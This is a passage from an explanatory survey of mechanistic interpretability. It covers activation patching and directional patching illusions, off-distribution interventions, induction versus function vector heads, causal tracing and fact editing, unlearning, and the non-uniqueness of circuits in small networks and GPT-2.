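Here Y is the model's score and h is the component under test. When either head is enough, I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which exactly cancels the denoising effect of 1. When both are needed, I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The sign of I therefore suggests how a component works with the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers have negative interactions, so noising fails to detect them. The duplicate token and previous token heads have almost no denoising effect, because they matter only when other heads are working too.

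Whether this matters in practice depends on the prompts. For subject–verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word, the two methods ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For the names task with three random names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was about 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. When the correlation is low, the head ranked most important for a task may depend on the direction of patching.

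Another remedy is to remove components together. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that, in one set of experiments on transformers that sort sequences, removing certain components one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1%, while removing them all at once reduced it by 43.8%. But nobody can test every combination, because even GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ possible sets.

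Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of the possible sets of heads. They reasoned that if their circuit included everything the model uses, then removing any set of heads from the circuit should have about the same effect as removing that set from the full model. This held for random sets and for whole classes of heads. They then searched deliberately for sets where it would fail, and found one that left the logit gaps of the circuit and the full model 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original gap. Evidently, something outside the circuit could do much of the circuit's work. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) applies similar logic to single parts. If removing a part does more harm in the isolated circuit than in the full model, the full model probably contains a substitute. Researchers can also find entire circuits that differ in structure but do the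 same job, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes.

### Patching along a direction

The tests so far can miss components that matter. When researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component, they can also make the opposite mistake and find a direction that the model doesn't use. If h is the current activation, h′ the activation on another input, and v a direction of length 1, the patch is

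h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Patching along a direction v replaces the activation's component along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used a network with three hidden units to show what can go wrong. For an input x, the units h₁, h₂ and h₃ have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is 2·h₂ + h₃. Because h₂ is always 0, the output is always x, and the signal travels through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁ at all.

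Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out h₃, and patch from x = −1 into x = 1:

1. The activation for x = 1 is (1, 0, 1), so v·h = 1/√2.
2. The activation for x = −1 is (−1, 0, −1), so v·h′ = −1/√2.
3. The difference is −√2, and −√2 times v is (−1, −1, 0).
4. The patched activation is (0, −1, 1), and the output is 2·(−1) + 1 = −1.

The output flips to −1, as it would if v carried the input. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would not change the output, because the output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ has the same value on both inputs. Patching the combined direction works because h₁ differs between the inputs and h₂ affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ "disconnected", h₂ "dormant", and the result an interpretability illusion.

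They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's name task. The S-inhibition heads pass information about which position to avoid to the name movers. The layer 8 MLP lies between them but plays little part in the task. They learned a direction in this MLP using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the intended effect. Patching along this direction reduced the logit gap by 46.7%, but patching the MLP's whole activation, which includes that direction, increased the gap by 8%. The MLP's output matrix maps at least 2,304 of the hidden layer's 3,072 dimensions to zero, so activity in them doesn't affect the output. When they removed the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions, patching reduced the gap by only 13.5%.

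A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 passed the same checks. Patching along it removed 140.7% of the gap, so the model usually preferred the wrong name. The effect was still 127.5% after Makelov and colleagues took out the part that the name movers can't use. They therefore object to inferring a role from a successful patch alone, not to patching directions in general.

### Is it an illusion?

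Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for illusions would also reject good explanations. In the toy network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the second vector has no effect on the output because 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone, again from x = −1 into x = 1, gives 0.6, whereas patching along the full h₃ direction gives −1. That is 20% of the full effect, so h₃ fails the test. The same calculation for (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 40%, so the supposedly illusory direction does better on the test than h₃.

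This is a strong objection to relying on that test alone. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction in the toy network depends on the choice of axes, since rotating the hidden layer would give v the role of h₃. But they also have evidence from GPT-2 to which the objection doesn't apply. Patching the whole MLP did not move the model towards the wrong name. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, though a random MLP can't have learned to pass on the position of a name.

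Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that when several components share a job, one of them can matter without being able to change the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' own experiments give this argument some support. Head 9.9 is the strongest name mover, but their method never swapped the correct name by changing that head alone, so head 9.9 would also fail the stricter test of changing the answer. The method had to change up to 11 heads to do as well as it could with the whole layer.

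A third objection is about factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues reported the illusion in a larger model. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction will probably work only for that pair, so it is poor evidence about how the model recalls facts in general. The directions for the name task don't have this weakness, since Makelov and colleagues tested them on new names and sentence templates.

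### Activations outside the normal range

No input could produce the toy network's patched activation, (0, −1, 1), because h₂ is always 0 without patching. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that this is common. For example, suppose that a network's normal activations for some category fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle although both originals are on its edge. Grant and colleagues also found that three widely used methods, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search, push activations in language models away from their normal distribution.

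Replacing a component's activations can produce values that the model never produces on normal inputs. Often this does no harm, because later layers ignore the difference. In other cases it activates a pathway that the model never normally uses. In one example, a hidden unit outputs h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ when this is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's normal activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B, and the unit outputs 0 for all four. To turn B into A, a researcher might add the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. This unit alone makes the network switch to class A, although it plays no part in recognising A on normal inputs.

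Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. Which units respond matters if someone takes the patch as evidence of how the network normally recognises A, but not if an engineer only wants a reliable way to make the network answer A.

Nobody knows all the pathways in a real model, so it is hard to measure how often interventions mislead in this way. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted their own pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". When distributed alignment search learned a direction in a model with one of the more easily detectable kinds of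 pathway, between 81% and 100% of its successes on this task relied mainly on the planted pathway, so a high success rate was not evidence about the model's own mechanism.

Rejecting patches that land far from normal activations would have made things worse on this task, because patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine successes were. This may be because the pathways let a small change alter the model's decision. Liu and Chen had better results with a check on later layers, where they forced neurons to stay within their normal ranges and measured how much of the effect disappeared. In GPT-2 small, penalising unusual activity in later layers while learning the direction cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

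In the original models, which had no planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, and no successful patches of a whole activation did. But when Liu and Chen barred a search from using the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B depended on such neurons. The same search often succeeded in Pythia-6.9B with no sign of this dependence, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that real information can be spread over many directions.

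Liu and Chen also tested their measure on pathways they had planted. It detected 80% to 94% of the successes that came from pathways that pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that came from pathways built from unusual combinations of ordinary values. Pathways of the latter kind could therefore be common in the original models without showing up in these results.

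## Does a result found with one measure hold for the function named?

Even a clean ablation or patching experiment shows only that a measured quantity changed, such as the loss or the probability of an answer. Researchers usually describe the result with a more familiar phrase, such as "in-context learning" or "where the model stores a fact". If the phrase covers several measurable quantities, a result about one may not hold for another. This has caused confusion about two of the best-known findings on language models, one about induction heads and one about how models store facts.

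### Induction heads and later tokens

The usual test for induction heads gives a model the same sequence of random tokens twice, so that it can predict the repeat only by drawing on the first occurrence. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used 50 tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, and their repeats, r′₁ to r′₅₀. They gave each head an induction score:

S = Σᵢ A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) / total attention

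Here A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the head's attention, at the repeat of token i, to the token that followed token i the first time. A head that attended only to that token would score 1. The score measures attention but not copying, so a head could in principle score highly without raising the predicted probability of the token it attends to.

Olsson and colleagues connected induction heads to in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones:

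D = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

A lower loss means better prediction, so D is high when a longer context helps. In models with at least two layers, D rose early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, then stayed roughly constant. A difference of 0.4 nats means the correct token gets about 1.5 times the probability, as a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same short period in which D rose.

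Something else could have caused both changes, such as the model learning to combine its layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that one-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads, could form them. D then rose in those models too. They also ablated heads in small models and found that nearly all of D came from induction heads in the models without MLPs. They had no ablations for their largest models, so they relied on correlations and on those models' resemblance to small ones.

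Some induction heads did more than copy repeated text. One, in a 40-layer model, attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another attended mostly to earlier examples of the right category in a made-up classification task. These cases made it plausible that induction heads also help models learn tasks from examples, but didn't show how much the models' success at such tasks depends on the heads.

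### Function vector heads

Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Other studies had traced this ability to a different group of heads, whose combined output encodes the task. Adding this encoding, called a function vector, to the model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

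Yin and Steinhardt scored heads for this function in three steps:

1. They averaged the head's activation over prompts with correct examples of a task.
2. They shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was.
3. They replaced the head's activation on a shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and recorded how much more probable the correct answer became.

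One study compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It counted the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function vector score as function vector heads. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove some of the effect of function vectors.

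Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Ablating heads chosen by induction score alone lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads, but less than ablating function vector heads. They then repeated the ablations, leaving the top 2% of function vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

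The loss measure, D, gave a different ranking. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed D more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, ablating either kind had little more effect than ablating random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the large effects that Olsson and colleagues found in their small models. Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion rule and the differences between the models may explain the discrepancy.

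Yin and Steinhardt chose function vector heads for their effect on few-shot tasks, so it is not very surprising that these heads matter for few-shot accuracy, although the final test used different tasks. The negative result about induction heads doesn't have this weakness. But the exclusion rule leaves heads in the model if they score highly on both measures, so the result can't show whether those heads help through induction, function vectors or both.

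### One name for two quantities

If F is few-shot accuracy, the faulty argument about induction heads runs:

1. Induction heads account for much of D.
2. D is in-context learning.
3. In-context learning is F.
4. Therefore induction heads account for much of F.

Lines 2 and 3 each use the phrase "in-context learning" in a common way. Line 4 follows only if the phrase means the same thing in both, which would make D and F the same quantity. But in the larger models, removing induction heads affects D more than removing function vector heads does, and affects F less. D and F are therefore different quantities, so line 4 does not follow.

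This isn't a failure of substitution in an opaque context, which involves two names for one thing. Here, one name covers two quantities.

Olsson and colleagues described both uses of the phrase. They chose the loss measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and noted that it correlates on average with performance on specific tasks. That correlation doesn't show that both quantities depend on the same heads. Summarising their result as "induction heads explain how models learn tasks from examples" wrongly treats a result about loss as a result about task performance. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason their findings seem to contradict earlier ones, with the overlap between the heads and the earlier focus on small models as lesser reasons.

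### Does more induction produce better learning?

Induction heads could still matter for few-shot learning by helping other heads to develop. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards. Many eventual function vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later declined, and no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

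Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help models develop function vectors later. On another interpretation, these heads perform both functions, and their induction scores fall because they spread their attention more widely. This interpretation is harder to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function vector heads that have low induction scores. To test the first idea, researchers would have to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still formed. Ablating heads in a trained model can't test it, because any help from induction would have come earlier.

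Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the reverse and encouraged induction during training. They mixed ordinary text with snippets, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. At first they inserted a snippet before about half of the ordinary passages, then gradually reduced that share to zero. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, and compared each with a model trained on only ordinary text with the same amount of computation.

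At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made strong induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number, but few-shot results hardly changed. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best model trained with snippets was within 0.3 points of the ordinary model at every size. On 19 simpler tasks, such as choosing the next item in a series, results were similar at the two smaller sizes, but the ordinary model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

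Sabry and Belz then ablated the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the relative change in performance on the 19 simpler tasks.

| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
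| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The ordinary models lost more performance when their induction heads were removed. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it, perhaps because the snippets produced several heads that could replace one another. The 17% gain from removing random heads suggests that the smallest model's figures are noisy.

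The evidence that stronger induction doesn't help is also weaker at 1 billion parameters, because the ordinary model at that size had both stronger early induction heads and better results. The snippets replaced some ordinary text, and models trained with them predicted ordinary text less well at every size, which could have hidden a benefit from induction.

The damage in the table is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's results, since they found similar damage before they applied their exclusion rule. Sabry and Belz chose heads by induction score, so some of those heads may also have carried function vectors.

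### Tracing a fact through a network

A statement such as "the model stores this fact in its middle layers" raises the same problem. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the method works like this:

1. Run the model normally, save its activations and record the probability of "Seattle".
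2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one activation restored from the normal run, and record how much of the lost probability returns.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention in later layers carries the information to the end of the prompt.

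Causal tracing changes activations, which exist only while the model processes a prompt, but whatever the model retains between prompts must be in its weights. Meng and colleagues therefore also developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact by changing one matrix in one MLP. They treated this matrix W as a memory that returns a value Wk when given a key k. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes as k the MLP's internal activations for "Space Needle", and finds an output v that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

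W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v, so the layer now returns the new value for the name. The matrix C summarises the keys the layer receives on ordinary text and helps limit changes to other memories.

After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard test and 88.1% of the time when the question was reworded. They took this as further evidence that MLPs in the middle layers store facts.

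### Editing a fact somewhere else

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, that layer should be a good place to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at several layers, used ROME to insert a false answer at each of the same layers, and calculated

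rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit made the false answer certain.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME could still rewrite them in layer 6.

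The weak correlation does not seem to be mainly due to ROME's high success rate. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

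The relationship was closest when the editing task was designed to resemble causal tracing, by training the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject's name. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing finds where activations carry information about a fact, and editing finds where changing the weights can alter the answer. The phrase "where the model stores the fact" can mean either. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from others, so many layers could store a fact even though only some do. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well.

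The result therefore refutes the inference from a fact's traced layer to the best layer for editing it, but not causal tracing as an account of how activations carry facts. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with revealing the importance of the last token of the subject's name, which is where ROME works best on average.

### Does a successful edit reveal a location?

The inference in the other direction is no more reliable. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examined a method for making a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. The method uses probes to find the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then shifts those activations in the direction associated with true answers. Shifting the chosen heads worked far better than shifting random ones, which seemed to show that the chosen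 heads encode truthfulness.

But the probes and the shifts came from the same activations, so the shifts may have suited the random heads poorly. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits to the chosen heads worked about as well as finetuning across the whole model, but edits to random heads often did too. They then edited 24 heads one at a time. Five of these edits each matched the finetuned model, though none of the five heads had stood out in the probing.

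These edits were trained on examples of truthful answers, so they could add a way of producing such answers rather than adjusting an existing one. Their success shows that a head can control the behaviour, but not that it normally does. The heads found by probing did keep a slight advantage when the edits were meant to change the probabilities of fixed answers rather than the answers the model wrote. Wang and Veitch suggest that those heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, though they don't consider the evidence strong.

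### Editing the lookup stage

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, but argue that a more detailed account of the mechanism can improve editing. They divide factual recall into two stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, some MLPs look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to identify the extraction stage. An edit there may leave the original fact in the residual stream, where other components can still use it.

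For facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues located the lookup stage by training probes to predict the sport and finding the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For more varied facts, they used path patching to find the MLPs that affected the answer through the extraction components. They then finetuned only the lookup MLPs in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared the results with those from finetuning other parts or the whole model.

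One experiment edited models to change the sport they associated with 16 or 64 athletes. Only edits to the lookup stage carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other methods by more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Probes on the early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly after the causal tracing edits, but much less often after the lookup edits.

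These results support the claim about the lookup stage's role, because that claim predicted which edits would still work when the question changed. But when the task was to change every player of one sport to golf, most methods did about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the experiment with individual athletes, because in the others the models relearned the facts too easily or not at all.

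Guo and colleagues disagree with Hase and colleagues less than it seems. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer to a given prompt, and found similar results with reworded prompts. Guo and colleagues tested whether the change would survive a different question format and further training. "Successful editing" can therefore mean different things, and the location of an edit may matter for some of them but not others.

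Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found a similar gap between outputs and weights in unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a trained model. Existing methods barely changed the weights that encoded a concept and mostly suppressed their use. Ablating those weights removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to extract it.

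### When researchers know the location

A search for a fact may fail because the search method is poor or because location doesn't matter. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities by choosing where to store the facts. They taught two language models facts about fictional authors while updating only the output weights of a random 10% of the MLP neurons. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those weights or the output weights of an equal number of other neurons.

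Knowing which neurons had learned the facts made almost no difference to unlearning them. Across four unlearning methods and five random seeds, the trade-off between forgetting these facts and retaining others was about the same whether the methods changed those neurons or others, and no difference came close to statistical significance. In a further test, Lee and colleagues tried to make each MLP's output match that of a model that had never learned the facts. Changing the other neurons worked about as well as changing the ones that had learned the facts.

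In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about location. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and confined each group's details to its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They measured how well unlearning methods targeted the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method scored 0.515, while a method given the correct weights scored 0.915. The existing method still suppressed the addresses almost as well.

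The difference became clearer when Boglioni and colleagues finetuned the models on other people's details and asked for each forgotten address 200 times. The method that used the known location leaked addresses for the fewest people. But for numerical details, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well. The two methods also used different training objectives, so precision may not be the only reason for the difference in leaks.

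Lee and colleagues measured what the models output after unlearning, and Boglioni and colleagues also measured what came back after further training. Changing other weights may suppress a fact without erasing it, which would fit both results. A direct test would apply the same objective to the correct weights and to random ones, then try to recover the facts from each model. Both teams also forced the facts into a small set of weights, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may spread facts more widely.

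Unlearning also depends on more than location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes location from entanglement, which is how much structure the knowledge being removed shares with knowledge the model should keep. For each of the three unlearning methods tested, with the data held fixed, less entangled models lost less of the knowledge they should have kept. So an engineer who knows exactly which weights hold a fact may still be unable to remove it without damaging other knowledge that depends on those weights.

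## Can several identifications pass the same tests?

Even when researchers agree on a measure, several explanations of a network may do equally well on it. Méloux and colleagues looked for such explanations in networks small enough to list the candidates. These networks compute logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation names the simpler logic gates, such as AND and OR, that the network combines to compute XOR, and the neurons that compute those gates. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

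### Three tests

Researchers who look for a circuit first can run it alone, with the rest of the network removed, and calculate

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which the circuit matches the network) / (all inputs)

A circuit with zero error, called a perfect circuit, still needs an interpretation. Méloux and colleagues assigned each neuron a logic gate and a cutoff, counting activations above the cutoff as 1 and those below it as 0. They call this mapping consistent if applying the gate to the neuron's inputs, once converted to 0s and 1s, always gives the same result as converting the neuron's actual activation. The test uses only ordinary runs of the network, without interventions.

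Researchers who start from an algorithm use interchange intervention accuracy. A network smaller than any in the study shows how it works:

h₁ = A + B

h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The output counts as 1 if y is above 0.5, and the network computes XOR. Suppose we propose that h₁ carries P = (A OR B), that h₂ carries Q = NOT (A AND B), and that the output is P AND Q. To test the claim about P, take (0, 0) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source:

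1. On the source, P = 1 and h₁ = 2.
2. On the base, Q = 1 and h₂ = 0.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but set P to 1. The output is 1 AND 1 = 1.
4. Run the network on the base, but set h₁ to 2. Then y = 2 − 0 = 2, which counts as 1.

The outputs agree, although XOR is 0 for both of the original inputs. The four possible inputs give 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of base and source. The outputs agree on all 16, so the accuracy for P is 1. The accuracy for Q is also 1.

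An identification can also fail the test. If we propose instead that h₁ carries A AND B, then moving h₁'s value from (0, 1) into (0, 0) should leave y unchanged, since A AND B is 0 for both inputs, but y rises from 0 to 1.

Even a perfect score doesn't determine where P is. If an extra layer copied h₁ and h₂ before the output, P would also score 1 at the copy of h₁. Under Méloux and colleagues' definition, these two placements would be incompatible, though they look more like two stages of one signal.

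### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues' main example was an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons. It contained 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in total. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they tried only two and found perfect mappings for both. There were 159 in total, excluding any already included in a broader mapping.

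Some of the interpretations counted in these totals differ only slightly. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit. In some of them, one neuron receives x = NOT (A AND B) and y = NOT (A OR B). Whenever y is 1, x is also 1, so "x OR y" and plain "x" give the same output in every case that occurs, and both pass the consistency test. Forcing x to 0 and y to 1 could distinguish them, but the test involves no interventions.

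Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts fell as networks were trained on more logic gates at once, from one up to four, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. Beyond four gates, the counts did not change significantly.

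The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain at least one.

### Searching a language model more than once

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes searches of GPT-2 small from 12 random starting points. The circuits were about equally faithful to the model, but any two typically shared 50–70% of their edges, the connections between components. (The overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either.)

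In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for different circuits by penalising edges that an earlier search had chosen. For completing sentences about Mary and John, they found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. When the researchers set all other connections to zero, each circuit gave the right name every time, yet the two overlapped by only 4.1%. After 20 such searches, just 11 of the 7,382 edges found in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

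Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads because all the circuits are already active in the undamaged model. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the circuits' existence. When they removed the smaller circuit from the full model, 93% of the larger one's edges remained, but accuracy fell to 46%, about chance level. An independent second route should have kept the model working, unless the few shared edges were essential to both.

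A circuit can also do a task in isolation by a method that the full model doesn't rely on. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of only three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. The circuit leaves out everything that normally directs the head's attention, so the head presumably attends to all positions equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more, which favors the right answer, "Mary". This shortcut wouldn't need any of the steps that direct attention in Wang and colleagues' account.

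### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges could perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model should predict the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. They searched for a circuit three times under each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

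Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 37% to 76% on average, depending on the model. Adding the edges that appeared in only one condition to the edges common to all conditions helped on other bands 81–97% as much as on the band where those edges were found, even though they had seemed specific to words of that frequency. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

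These tests could have missed real differences, so the researchers also trained small transformers that either copy from the prompt or use a memorised table, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The method found a difference in those six, as edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

An interchange test on the Pythia models seems to provide further support, but for two of the models it gives little evidence about how they reach their answers. The researchers moved the whole residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, and the output followed the source at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. They report this for the layer where it worked best, which in two of those models was the last layer. By then the model has largely computed its answer.

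### What depends on the analyst

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, kept the model and task fixed and varied the analysis. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account. He varied seven choices that researchers routinely make:

- the objective of the search
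- the kind of ablation
- the corrupted prompts
- the measure of success
- the threshold for circuit size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed

Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of analysis choices on GPT-2 small and the names task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. These statements differed in 73.2% of the pairs compared, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. Standardising the measure of success, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement between statements only to 59.4%.

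Much of this disagreement reflects differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at their location, 27.1% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random sets of edges. The answers "early layers" and "late layers", which he regards as contradictory, may be compatible. Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task detects the repeated name in early layers and copies the other name in late ones, so two analysts could each have found part of it.

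*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a similar instability when researchers replace the examples that define a concept with equivalent ones, and proposes stability guarantees as a remedy.

### Are the rival circuits interchangeable?

The Pythia study concludes that its circuits are interchangeable, and Mahale concludes that his aren't. Both compared circuits example by example. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples about whether they got the answer right. Mahale's agreed on 60.3%, but he corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa:

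κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

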